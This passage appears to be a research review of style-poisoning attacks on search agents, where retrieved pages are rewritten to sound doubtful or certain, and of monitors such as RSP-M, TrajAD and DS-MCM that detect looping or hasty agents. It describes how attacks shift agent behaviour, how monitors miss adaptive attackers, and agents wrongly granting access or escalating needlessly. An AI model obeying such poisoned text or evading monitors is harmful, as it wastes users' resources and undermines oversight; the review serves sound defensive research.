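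The repetition score has a similar problem because its useful range is roughly 0.5 to 1. A score near 0 would require a query's vector to point away from the earlier ones, which is rare for ordinary text. If the agent in the example had skipped the repeated search, its query for Crane's birth year would have had a vector at right angles to that of the only earlier query, and *V* would still have been 0.5. In the failed run, *V* rose above 0.8, but a score of 0.8 requires a cosine of only 0.6, and two legitimate questions about the same person could plausibly be that similar.

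*V* can also miss a long enough loop. If an agent cycles through *n* searches whose vectors are all at right angles, then after a full cycle the cosine between the next query and the average is 1/√*n*. *V* is 0.85 with two searches and 0.75 with four, although the agent is repeating itself exactly.

Low *V* is a poor sign of haste on multi-hop questions. To find the birthday of Radiohead's singer, an agent should search for the band, learn that the singer is Thom Yorke, and then search for his birthday. That correct second search lowers *V*, which Zhou and Wang would interpret as haste. It may also lower *A* by introducing a less closely related entity, and they would interpret that drop as paralysis. An agent that hastily answers after one search has no *V*, because the score can't be computed from fewer than two searches.

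The scores are also hard to compare across agent designs. For Tree of Thoughts, Zhou and Wang replace the word counts in *S* with the voting module's score for the best branch, and they calculate *V* from the searches on all branches. Candidates for the same step will often propose similar searches, so *V* could be high even without an attack. Their results tables give no average scores for any design, so the only published evidence of how the three scores respond to a doubtful document is the plot of one failed run.

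### The cost of a correct answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, introduced tokens per correct answer, under the name Tokens Per Correctness, to study models that search more than they need to. For each question, let *g* be the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. Then

tokens per correct answer = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number of correct responses

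where the sum covers all the questions. Declining to answer counts as correct if the question has no answer. Xie and colleagues divide one total by the other because a ratio for each question would be infinite whenever the model got the question wrong.

The weights convert reading and searching into an equivalent number of written tokens. A run that writes 400 tokens, reads 6,000 and searches three times scores 400 + 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,400. Xie and colleagues say they took the weights from typical prices of $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written and $5 per thousand searches. The token prices do give the formula's weight of 0.25 for reading, but a search at these prices costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens, and the formula counts it as 500. With the price-based search weight, the same run would score about 26,900, nearly all of it from searching. The published formula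 may therefore greatly understate over-verification by an agent whose searches are billed individually.

Zhou and Wang report only total tokens, so their results can be used only for the unweighted version. For their ReAct agents, the doubtful rewrite raised the figure from 2,500 to about 5,180, and the certain rewrite raised it from 1,800/0.72 = 2,500 to 1,600/0.55 ≈ 2,910. The starting points match by coincidence, since the models and datasets differ.

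This measure can greatly understate the harm of a wrong answer, because it counts only the wasted tokens. It rises by 107% with the doubtful rewrite and by 16% with the certain one, which makes the doubtful rewrite look far worse. Suppose instead that each wrong answer does as much harm as spending *W* tokens. The doubtful rewrite then adds 2,200 tokens and 0.01*W* per question, while the certain rewrite saves 200 tokens and adds 0.17*W*. The two do equal harm when *W* is 15,000, which is just under one cent's worth of tokens at $0.60 per million. The certain rewrite is therefore more harmful for almost any task where the answer matters.

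The ratio also doesn't show when a run stopped being useful. Xie and colleagues tried a more direct method on runs that ended with a correct answer. They removed the last search, then the last two, and so on, and made the model answer each time. They counted the fewest searches that still led to a correct answer as necessary and the rest as excess. This comes close to measuring over-verification. It would suit the runs with doubtful documents, since most of those ended with the right answer. However, it requires running the model many times per question, and it leaves out every run that failed.

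Even with a perfect count of excess searches, someone would still have to judge how much searching is reasonable, because an agent can't know in advance which checks will prove unnecessary. Xie and colleagues point out that a medical diagnosis justifies much more searching than a casual conversation.

### How well the monitor detects doubtful documents

RSP-M tracks the three scores during a run and raises an alarm when they pass set thresholds. Zhou and Wang compared it with counting steps and with using Gemini 2.5 to judge from the trace whether the agent was stuck in an unnecessary loop.

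| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | 0.72 | 42.0% |
| Model judge | 0.76 | 31.5% |
| RSP-M | 0.94 | 6.2% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the last column, Zhou and Wang set each detector to catch 95% of attacked runs and recorded the share of normal runs it flagged.

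A false positive rate of 6.2%, though low for a research prototype, is high for a deployed system. If one run in a thousand involves a poisoned document, 100,000 runs will include 100 attacks. RSP-M would catch 95 of them and raise about 6,200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 66 would be real. Zhou and Wang call the monitor viable for production, which seems too optimistic if an alarm stops the agent but more reasonable if it only triggers a quick second check.

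Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reach the same conclusion about rare failures and recommend using monitors to rank runs for human review. They tested detectors on simulated customer-service tasks, where most failures came from agents giving up too early. Step counting had an AUROC of 0.716, almost the same as in Zhou and Wang's experiment, and a cycle detector had 0.670. A model judge did worse than guessing, at 0.433, and labeled 99% of runs as failures.

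Step counting reached an AUROC of only 0.72, which suggests either that many attacked runs were hardly longer than usual or that many normal runs were also long. If a doubtful document added several steps to every run, step counts would separate attacked runs from normal ones quite well.

Zhou and Wang favour the second explanation, saying that hard questions, such as those needing four hops, legitimately take many steps. But they don't say where such questions came from, and HotpotQA's writers worked from pairs of paragraphs. If the normal runs contained few hard questions, the 6.2% is weak evidence of how often RSP-M would interrupt an agent doing difficult but necessary work. The description of the step-count baseline is also confusing, because its example threshold is more than ten steps, which a ReAct agent with a limit of ten could never reach.

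According to Zhou and Wang, RSP-M succeeds because a paralysed agent has high *V* and an *S* that stays low, while *S* fluctuates for an agent working on a hard question. But *S* would also stay low for an agent that writes plain thoughts, so the monitor might mistake a plain style for paralysis, especially if a developer moved it to a different model. Testing *V* by itself would help show how much the word lists add. If *V* alone reached an AUROC of 0.90, say, most of the monitor's success would come from detecting repeated searches.

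A monitor trained on one model's runs can work poorly on another's. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that learn what normal runs look like from features such as the meaning of each step's text and the tools used. One trained on a Qwen model's runs had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama model doing matched tasks, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

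Dubey also shows why AUROC is not enough by itself. On a collection of traces from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, about as many as random alarms at that rate would have caught. Zhou and Wang helpfully report a false positive rate too, but they don't give their thresholds or the number of traces. Choosing thresholds on the same traces used to test a monitor would make it look better than it is.

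They also acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers, who would try to cause the same harm without changing the scores much. They discuss RSP-M only in relation to loops, so whether it can detect haste is also unknown.

### Monitors for other kinds of failure

Several other groups published monitors in 2026, mostly for agents that fail without any attack. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to find errors in complete traces. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes one monitor that uses a language model to assess how the agent is doing and another that reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DS-MCM, a system that compares an agent's uncertainty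 with the uncertainty of its evidence.

| Monitor | What it uses | Failures in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP-M | Searches, hedges and names in the agent's own text | Runs with doubtful documents | AUROC of 0.94 |
| TrajAD | The full trace, including observations | Errors and loops that a language model wrote into good traces | Macro-F1 of 81.8% |
| Cognitive Companion, activation version | Activations in one layer of the agent's model | Loops and drift on open-ended tasks | AUROC of 0.840 on 35 examples |
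| DS-MCM | Token probabilities and retrieved documents | Ordinary failures on hard search tasks | Average accuracy up from 57.0% to 63.2% with the best model |

The results cannot be ranked because they measure different failures in different ways. It is more useful to compare whether each design could distinguish a needed check from a wasted one.

Liu and colleagues come closest to training a model on that distinction. They began with about 34,000 good traces and had a language model spoil a copy of each, which it managed for about 32,000. In about a third of the copies, it added useless loops or detours while leaving the outcome the same, which matches the definition of over-verification. Their fine-tuned model, with four billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 81.8%, against 70.4% for the same model without the training. (F1 here combines the share of alarms that are right with the share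 of errors caught, and macro-F1 averages it over normal and faulty traces.)

It is uncertain how well this would carry over to a style attack. Nothing the agent read explains a loop that someone inserts into a finished trace. But after the agent reads a document that expresses doubt, each extra search has an apparent reason, and a monitor that reads the observations will find that reason too. Zhou and Wang think this misled their judge into mistaking the added hesitation for thoroughness.

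TrajAD is also meant to identify the step where the error began, so that the agent can return to the step before it. It identified the right step and quoted roughly the right text in 53.8% of cases, while the untrained models did so in less than 10%. Liu and colleagues added the quotation requirement after noticing that models could score around 71.5% by guessing the step number. Naagarajan and Streif found the same weakness in their own data, where always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

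There is much less evidence for the Cognitive Companion, and Khan and Khan present their work as a feasibility study. The activation version adds no measurable running time, but its AUROC comes from 35 examples, only ten of them faulty, and the labels came from the other version of the monitor. A later run produced only three faulty examples, too few to calculate a score.

The version of the monitor that queries a language model reduced repetition by 52% to 62% in two sessions on the liar paradox and took about 11% more time. Across six tasks, its average effect on repetition was close to zero. Khan and Khan conclude that monitoring helps on open-ended tasks and is neutral or harmful on structured ones, but their summary doesn't match their results for individual tasks. The summary lists an average effect of 0.00 for the activation version on structured tasks, but the two individual effects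 are 0.00 and 0.73, which average about 0.37. Quality also improved in some runs where the monitor never intervened, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

DS-MCM is the most relevant to tone because it looks for both unexplained doubt and unexplained confidence. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Sun and colleagues group the retrieved documents into clusters by meaning and calculate the searching entropy,

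SE = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the documents in cluster *i*. If five documents all fall into one cluster, SE is 0. If they split four to one, it is 0.50, and if each has its own cluster, it is 1.61. Reasoning entropy, RE, is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next token as it writes its thoughts.

The monitor predicts RE from SE using a line fitted to past successful runs. It raises an alarm when the actual RE is more than two standard deviations from the prediction. High uncertainty is suspicious if the documents agree but acceptable if they disagree, while low uncertainty is suspicious if they disagree.

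In principle, this would catch an agent that a single doubtful page had unsettled while the other pages were clear, but in practice that depends on the clustering. If the clusters reflect only facts, the doubtful page will stay with the pages that agree with it, and the agent's doubt will look unjustified. If the clusters also reflect tone, the doubtful page will get its own cluster, SE will rise, and the doubt will look reasonable. Entropy and expressed doubt can also differ, since a model can write "perhaps" while being almost certain that "perhaps" is the next word. An agent that copied hedges fluently might therefore not raise RE at all. Sun and colleagues did not test attacks.

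Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zhou and Wang, took the opposite approach to hedges in *Beyond Content Safety*. Their monitor is a language model given a list of nine reasoning errors, including loops and premature conclusions, and instructed not to flag speculation such as "Maybe X is true". They tested it on chains of thought, some from models under attack. Gemini 3 Flash found the first faulty step in 94% of chains with loops and 92% of those with premature conclusions. Without the list, it found that step in 2% and 44%. A judge's performance evidently depends heavily on its prompt, so Zhou and Wang's single prompt may not show how well a model judge can perform.

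In the same study, annotators examined 200 reasoning chains from an attack that adds misleading passages to make models reason for longer. They classed about three quarters of the errors as misreadings of the problem and nearly all the rest as drifting off topic. They found almost no loops, so a monitor that looks for repetition could miss an agent that is wasting many tokens.

### After the alarm

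Zhou and Wang write in their conclusion that RSP-M "restores agent functionality", but they measured only detection. An alarm saves tokens only if it leads to a useful response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, something in the system detected the fault, but the response never removed it. The sample overstates the problem because it contains only failures, leaving out any run that detection rescued, but it does show that detecting a fault and fixing it are separate abilities.

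Some repairs do work on ordinary failures. Dubey reran each flagged run from the last step that had gathered facts. This corrected 45% of failures, compared with 16% for trying again, and raised the success rate from 52% to 73% using about one extra model call per run. In DS-MCM, an alarm prompts a second model to compare the current step with similar steps from past successes and failures and suggest a correction. On a benchmark of hard search questions, this raised one agent's accuracy from 51% to 62%. Without the comparison to the documents' uncertainty, accuracy was 57%, a difference of only five questions in a sample of 100. The whole system added 3% to 7% to the running time, while a critic that checked every step added 12% to 22%.

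Returning to an earlier step might not help against a document that expresses doubt, because the agent could retrieve the same page again. The monitor would have to remove the page or get the agent to disregard its tone. It would be simpler to make the agent answer as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. Many of Zhou and Wang's agents may have had the right answer before the extra searches began, and cutting off searches one at a time would show how many. An alarm for haste would instead have to send the agent back to check, so each false alarm would cause some over-verification.

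## Whether a hedge counts as a fact

Telling an agent to disregard a page's tone is safe only if the tone carries no information. Zhou and Wang rely on a similar condition when they define Reasoning-Style Poisoning as a change of tone that leaves the facts unchanged. The one rewritten document they print raises doubts about whether their method meets that condition.

### One birth date in three versions

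The document is a short HotpotQA biography of Scott Derrickson, an American film director born on July 16, 1966. The doubtful version keeps the date but attributes it to "secondary sources" and adds that "primary documentation remains fragmentary". It also mentions an unspecified "designation" that has recently come under scrutiny and needs cross-checking. The certain version also keeps the date, but presents the biography as universally understood and says the answer is "straightforwardly this".

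Zhou and Wang stress that the dates, names and places are identical in all three versions, so a fact-checker comparing them would find no error. The added sentences would also be hard to refute because they don't identify any missing record or critic. That may matter more for security than whether we call them style or content.

Still, "the documentation is fragmentary" is a claim about the world, and it is false if good records of Derrickson's birth exist. Zhou and Wang say the method portrays information as conflicted or incomplete "regardless of the actual clarity of the facts", so when the facts are clear, the rewritten page contains a false claim about the evidence.

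Zhou and Wang come close to conceding that a hedge counts as a fact. They argue, under the heading "Hesitation is Content", that a paraphrasing defence fails because the phrase about fragmentary documentation is a valid detail about the source's reliability. This seems to contradict their taxonomy, which lists the attack as one that changes no facts.

Whether a hedge counts as a fact affects how to defend an agent. Rewriting every page in neutral language would be a safe fix if the added doubt is only style, but it would also delete honest warnings if the doubt is a claim about evidence.

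### Which wording deserves a reaction

Some rewrites change only the register, meaning how formal or wordy a text sounds. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "the opening of the bridge took place in 1931" give the same information, so a careful reader should treat them alike. If an agent searched longer after reading the wordier sentence, that would be strong evidence that style alone can change reasoning.

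A claim that a source is unreliable does deserve a reaction. Suppose an agent thinks a date is right with probability *p*, and let *W* again be the harm of a wrong answer, measured in tokens. A check costs *c* tokens and would correct a wrong date with probability *d*. The check is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*dW* > *c*

Let *W* be 10,000, *c* be 1,000 and *d* be 0.9. If the agent is 98% sure of the date, the left side is 180 and it should answer. If a warning about the records lowers its confidence to 80%, the left side is 1,800 and it should check.

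The formula also shows when the agent should stop searching. Once the agent has searched all the available documents and found nothing new, *d* is close to zero, and another search is a waste however uncertain the page's wording is. So one extra search after reading the doubtful biography may be reasonable, but a fourth search for the same birth date is a malfunction. The doubt also has to concern a fact needed to answer the question, so uncertainty about Derrickson's birthday is no reason to search if the question is about his nationality.

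A careful reader should give almost no weight to a page's claim about what the answer is, because a biographer, for example, can't know what question an agent will bring to the biography. "The answer is straightforwardly this" is closer to an instruction to stop than to a confident tone, so if an agent answers wrongly after reading it, the tone may not be the cause.

Single words such as "perhaps" are harder to classify. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a useful test in its prompt for extracting hedges. A phrase counts as a hedge only if it would fit "in any new sentence about any topic", which excludes phrases that mention biographical accounts or historical records. "Perhaps" therefore counts as a hedge, unlike the remark about fragmentary documentation.

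Even a hedge that passes can be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often two models were right when they expressed different levels of confidence in their answers. A Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it used words like "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model's accuracy fell in the same order. Hedges on web pages may be less reliable than these models' hedges about their own answers, but a reader who ignored all hedges would probably lose useful information.

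Researchers who extract facts from text have long treated hedges as part of the content. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) marked speculative and negated statements in biomedical texts because most fact extraction from such texts depends on detecting them. By contrast, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a rewriting prompt that instructs a model to preserve the meaning and adjust only the "tone". But the prompt also includes a probability distribution for how much confidence each hedge conveys, and by most standards a change from 90% to 60% confidence changes the meaning.

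### What happens when agents lose the hedges

The best evidence that agents use hedges as information comes from *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), a study of agents that act on stored memories. In the main test, an access-control agent reads a memory that wrongly describes an employee, Alice, as an administrator, when she is a "viewer", the lowest of four levels. The agent then decides whether to grant her requests, deny them or escalate them for review. Kwon varied only the wording of the false claim, then repeated the test with an agent that approves expenses and has an inflated figure for the remaining budget.

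The table gives the range of error rates across five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Wording of the false claim | Wrongly granted access | Wrongly approved expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Attributed to a user | 0.47 to 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Attributed to an official record | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
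| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.38 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

The repeated values of 0.81 and 0.38 reflect the mix of requests, so the differences between rows matter more than the values. A hedge often prevented the error, but naming a source made almost no difference. Kwon also reversed the test, so that Alice was an administrator and the memory called her a viewer. A flat statement then made all three models tested deny her legitimate requests, so the agents weren't just inclined to say yes. With "probably", two of the three stopped denying them.

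The most reliable wording in the table is a claim about the record, much like Zhou and Wang's remark about fragmentary documentation. However, Kwon's wider test of hedges suggests that their attack does not work mainly through such claims. With three phrasings of each kind, wrong grants averaged 0.00 to 0.13 for words like "probably" and 0.00 to 0.27 for statements that nobody had confirmed the claim. Both kinds of hedge have an effect, and which has the larger effect depends on the task and the exact words.

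Some hedges had little effect. On four of the five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong grants of access as the flat statement. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never addressed the word "reportedly" in their written reasoning for the 19 grants Kwon examined from each. Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway. This fits poorly with the imitation hypothesis, since a model can evidently read a doubtful word, or even discuss the doubt, without acting more cautiously.

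Caution was always right in these tests because the memories were false. Kwon also gave the agents correct memories labelled as unverified, which is closer to Zhou and Wang's attack. Haiku then escalated 74% of the requests it could have decided itself. Sonnet escalated 42%, Llama 19%, GPT-4o-mini 14% and Qwen none. The same sensitivity to doubt that prevented wrong grants caused unnecessary escalations when the memories were true.

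A second source removed much of this conflict. When Kwon let three of the models check a false memory against a reliable staff directory, those models made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. Zhou and Wang's agents may have had no such source.

All of Kwon's scenarios are artificial, so the error rates don't show how often such errors happen in practice. The rates also vary by model. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the main five, made no wrong grants after "probably" and similar words, and its error rate for hearsay was only 0.05.

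Kwon's evidence that memory systems remove hedges is weaker than the evidence that agents respond to hedges. The test remark, which contained no hedge, said that Alice had been promoted last week and that her clearance was now admin. In every trial, two products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote the remark as a plain fact, dropping the attribution to a user. A store that kept the original words never did this.

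In a better example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), mem0 was given "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored as fact that she had been promoted, with an approximate date that it had made up. An automatic checker flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 wrote from hedged remarks. It also flagged one of the five from confident remarks, but that was a false alarm.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also instructed the model that writes the memories to keep any hedges. The rate of wrong grants after hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on confident statements. An agent trained to ignore doubtful wording as a defence against style attacks would lose this benefit.

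Dropping uncertainty can also stop an agent from checking. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores the conclusion that a software service failed. The agent becomes less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the service is working.

### Biased phrasing in Google DeepMind's taxonomy

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sorts malicious web content into six classes by what it targets: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the dynamics among many agents, or the human overseer. The reasoning class includes "Biased Phrasing, Framing & Contextual Priming", defined as filling a source with emotional or authoritative language to skew the agent's conclusions. Planting false statements in a document collection belongs to the memory class.

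This separation of phrasing from falsehood has the same problem as Zhou and Wang's. Franklin and colleagues' example of biased phrasing is calling a product "the industry-standard solution". That sounds like praise, but it is also a claim about what an industry uses, which may be false. They acknowledge that their categories can overlap.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. For biased phrasing, the paper mostly cites evidence that models have biases. In one study, models' answers to logically equivalent maths problems skewed higher when the problem used the word "more" and lower when it used "less". In another, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading traumatic stories. These results make it plausible that wording can distort an agent's reasoning, but none of the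 cited studies tests whether a doubtful document makes an agent search longer.

### A test that keeps the facts fixed

A clean test would need at least four versions of each document. In the footbridge example, they might look like this.

| Version of the page | Evidence in the other documents | What a careful agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | They support 1931 | Answer |
| Neutral rewrite, as long as the hedged versions | They support 1931 | Answer |
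| Unwarranted hedge | They support 1931 | Check briefly, then answer |
| Warranted hedge | A better source gives 1932 | Check, then correct the date |

Comparing the original with the neutral rewrite would show the effect of length and of having a model rewrite the page. Comparing the neutral rewrite with the unwarranted hedge would show the effect of the doubt itself. The two hedged pages should be identical, and only the other documents should differ, so that the agent can't know at first whether the doubt is justified. A sensible agent would start checking in both cases and stop once it had seen the evidence. An agent that kept searching after finding strong support for 1931 would be over-verifying.

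The hedged pages should use only general hedging words like "perhaps". Claims about missing records and a wordy but confident rewrite, which tests the effect of register, need separate conditions. Otherwise, a rise in token use could come from the hedging, the claims about missing records, or the register.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) shows how to handle several of these details. It tested whether notes about a claim's uncertainty survive when a model compresses them. Labelled fields preserved the uncertainty about 15 percentage points more often than remarks in brackets. To rule out length as the cause, Kwon padded the bracketed remarks with an irrelevant sentence, which didn't help preserve the uncertainty. The scoring model was not told which format each result came from.

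The number of different documents matters too. Kwon measured a difference of only 3.7 points on each of two models with the first ten claims, but 15.8 and 15.3 points on the same models with sixty claims. Kwon then wrote sixty new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and measured a difference of 15.6 points on one of the models. Running the original ten pages many times would not have corrected the first estimate.

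People also need to check that each rewrite keeps the meaning. Zhou and Wang mention a high "factual F1", but their tables don't include it and they describe no human check. Comparing facts would probably miss a change in hedging. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon tested whether two models could spot memories that could mislead a later reader. One missed 14 of 20 and the other 10, with explanations that the "core fact" had survived. A judge that overlooks deleted hedges may well overlook added ones too.

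The checkers should therefore compare names and dates and also answer questions about belief, such as how likely it is that the bridge opened in 1931, how good the records are, and whether the page is presented as settling the reader's question. If people think the date is 95% likely to be right after reading the original and 70% after reading the rewrite, the meaning has changed even though the date is the same.

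At least two people should do this independently, without knowing which version they are reading. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon was the only human rater and agreed with the model judge on 43 of 50 items. In five of the seven disagreements, Kwon marked a claim as absent when its content was present.

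## Certainty, politeness and sarcasm in questions and passages

Researchers changed the tone of what language models read before anyone tried it on agents. In most of these experiments, the model gets a question, sometimes with a few passages, and answers once. The results can show whether tone changes an answer, but few can show whether it changes how much the model searches.

### Fifty ways to begin an answer

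In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), a different team from Zhou and Wang, followed trivia questions with the opening words of an answer. A question about the capital of France might end with "I think it's", and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would complete the sentence. Some of the 50 openings weakened the speaker's commitment ("maybe it's"), some strengthened it ("I'm certain it's"), and some named a source ("Wikipedia says it's"). The questions came from four sets, one of which asked only about capital cities.

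On the capitals, GPT-3 scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings, so the paper reports that accuracy varied by more than 80%. Typical differences were much smaller. Across all four sets, accuracy averaged 47% after weakening phrases and 40% after strengthening ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. Phrases that indicated a source, including vague ones such as "I heard", improved accuracy on three of the four sets, but naming a specific source did not help consistently.

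To explain the gap, they searched the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In the part from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "it must be" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "maybe it's" are more common in answers, appearing 436 times per million words there and 222 times in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often soften it to be polite. A model that had learned this pattern might treat "I'm sure" as a sign that the writer is confused.

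The explanation fits the result, but the evidence is only correlational. GPT-3 was trained on a different collection of text, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on text without the pattern. They ruled out one alternative, that rare phrases do worse just because they are rare.

Like Zhou and Wang's account of style attacks, this explanation involves imitation, but not haste. GPT-3 wrote only ten tokens, so it had no checks to skip, yet confident wording still made it less accurate. A drop in an agent's accuracy after it reads a confident document is therefore not, by itself, evidence of haste.

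The position of the phrases also matters. They formed the start of the model's own answer, so the model had to continue text that already sounded certain. Putting them there is closer to altering a model's chain of thought than to altering a page it retrieves.

Zhou and colleagues also tested other OpenAI models. The table compares accuracy after certainty markers with accuracy after hedges.

| Model | After certainty markers | After hedges | Gap in percentage points |
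|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 9.1% | 7.9% | −1.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 39.2% | 46.8% | 7.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 2.9 |

The gap grew with size among the original GPT-3 models, then shrank in the two later models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. That training may have made the models less sensitive to wording. GPT-4 may also have learned more of the answers well enough that an odd phrase didn't change its responses.

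### Polite and rude questions

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, which they created by adding a courteous or insulting sentence before each question. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite questions to 84.8% for very rude ones.

Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so the whole gap is two questions. If rudeness corrected two answers and changed nothing else, the evidence would be about as strong as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless report very small p-values because they ran the same 50 questions ten times and treated the runs as their sample. That tests whether the gap would recur on these questions but provides little evidence about any others.

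The earlier result did not recur when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, ran the 50 questions on ChatGPT-4o again. The model scored 82.2% with very polite wording and 82.6% with very rude wording, a difference of a fifth of a question. The neutral wording, which had scored in the middle before, came last at 80.4%.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used 1,446 questions in six subjects and compared the tones question by question, which is a better test. Of their 54 comparisons across three models, four were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The largest of the four differences was in philosophy, where very rude wording lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 3.2 points relative to neutral wording.

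Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects largely fade when the subjects are pooled into sciences and humanities. Pooling reduced the largest gap to 1.9 points, but three of the 18 pooled comparisons were still significant, a higher share than before pooling. Rudeness probably lowers some models' scores by a point or two, which is the opposite direction from the 2025 result on ChatGPT-4o.

The 2026 paper also includes a larger experiment, which uses 570 questions from MMLU (a broad exam for language models) and two more extreme tones, flattery and threats.

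| Model | Best tone | Worst tone | Spread in points, all seven tones | Spread without flattery and threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Flattering, 60.5% | 12.5 | 6.0 |

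Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest when threatened, while two other models scored lowest, so there is no general rule about which tone helps. The larger effects are unlikely to be noise. With flattery, Flash Lite answered about 59 fewer of the 570 questions correctly, a significant drop in a question-by-question test. GPT-5-nano had seemed unaffected by tone on the original 50 questions, scoring above 99% in every tone, but those questions were evidently too easy to reveal any sensitivity.

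In initial tests, Flash Lite's response time varied by as much as 40% across tones. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may affect how much a model reasons before it answers, which would bear on over-verification, though they call this explanation speculative. Response times also depend on how busy the servers are, so a count of reasoning tokens would be a better test. Dobariya and Kumar also told the models to reply with a single letter and not explain, which left little visible reasoning for tone to change.

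### Reworded questions in systems that search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the best passages to a model along with the question. A change of wording can then worsen both the search results and the model's interpretation of the text.

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, had a model rewrite thousands of questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also made ungrammatical versions by adding typos or by translating the question into Afrikaans and back. The table gives average falls across four datasets, using one of their two retrievers. Nine language models produced the answers. The falls are relative, so a drop from 50% to 45% counts as 10%.

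| Change to the question | Fall in finding the answer in the top five passages | Fall in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 6% | 7% |
| Less formal | 12% | 12% |
| Harder to read | 14% | 16% |
| Typos | 15% | 13% |
| Translated and back | 20% | 28% |

The last column reflects errors in both search and answering, because a model that receives the wrong passages will often answer wrongly. On PopQA, one of the datasets, models lost 22.5% of their accuracy on average with retrieval, but only 10.8% when they answered from memory. Informal wording barely affected models answering from memory, so most of its harm probably came through the search.

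This matters for style attacks because the attack in Zhou and Wang's experiments acted only on the model's reading and bypassed the search, which seems to be the more fragile stage.

Cao and colleagues' results also show that exact match can overstate how much a change in style hurts accuracy. Polite rewrites of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, lowered exact match by 45%, but the share of responses that contained the right answer fell by less than 10%. The models were giving wordier replies, which exact match penalises.

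None of the four datasets is multi-hop. On HotpotQA, which is, *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports that a more formal tone had a small effect on retrieval. Recall in the top five results fell from 71.8% to 69.3% with one retriever and from 60.8% to 54.2% with a keyword search. Heavy typos lowered the first retriever's recall much further, to 47.8%.

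*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that decide when to search, which makes these systems the closest to agents. One of them used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. On the multi-hop dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, it answered 63.4% of the original questions correctly and 50.6% of the misspelled ones.

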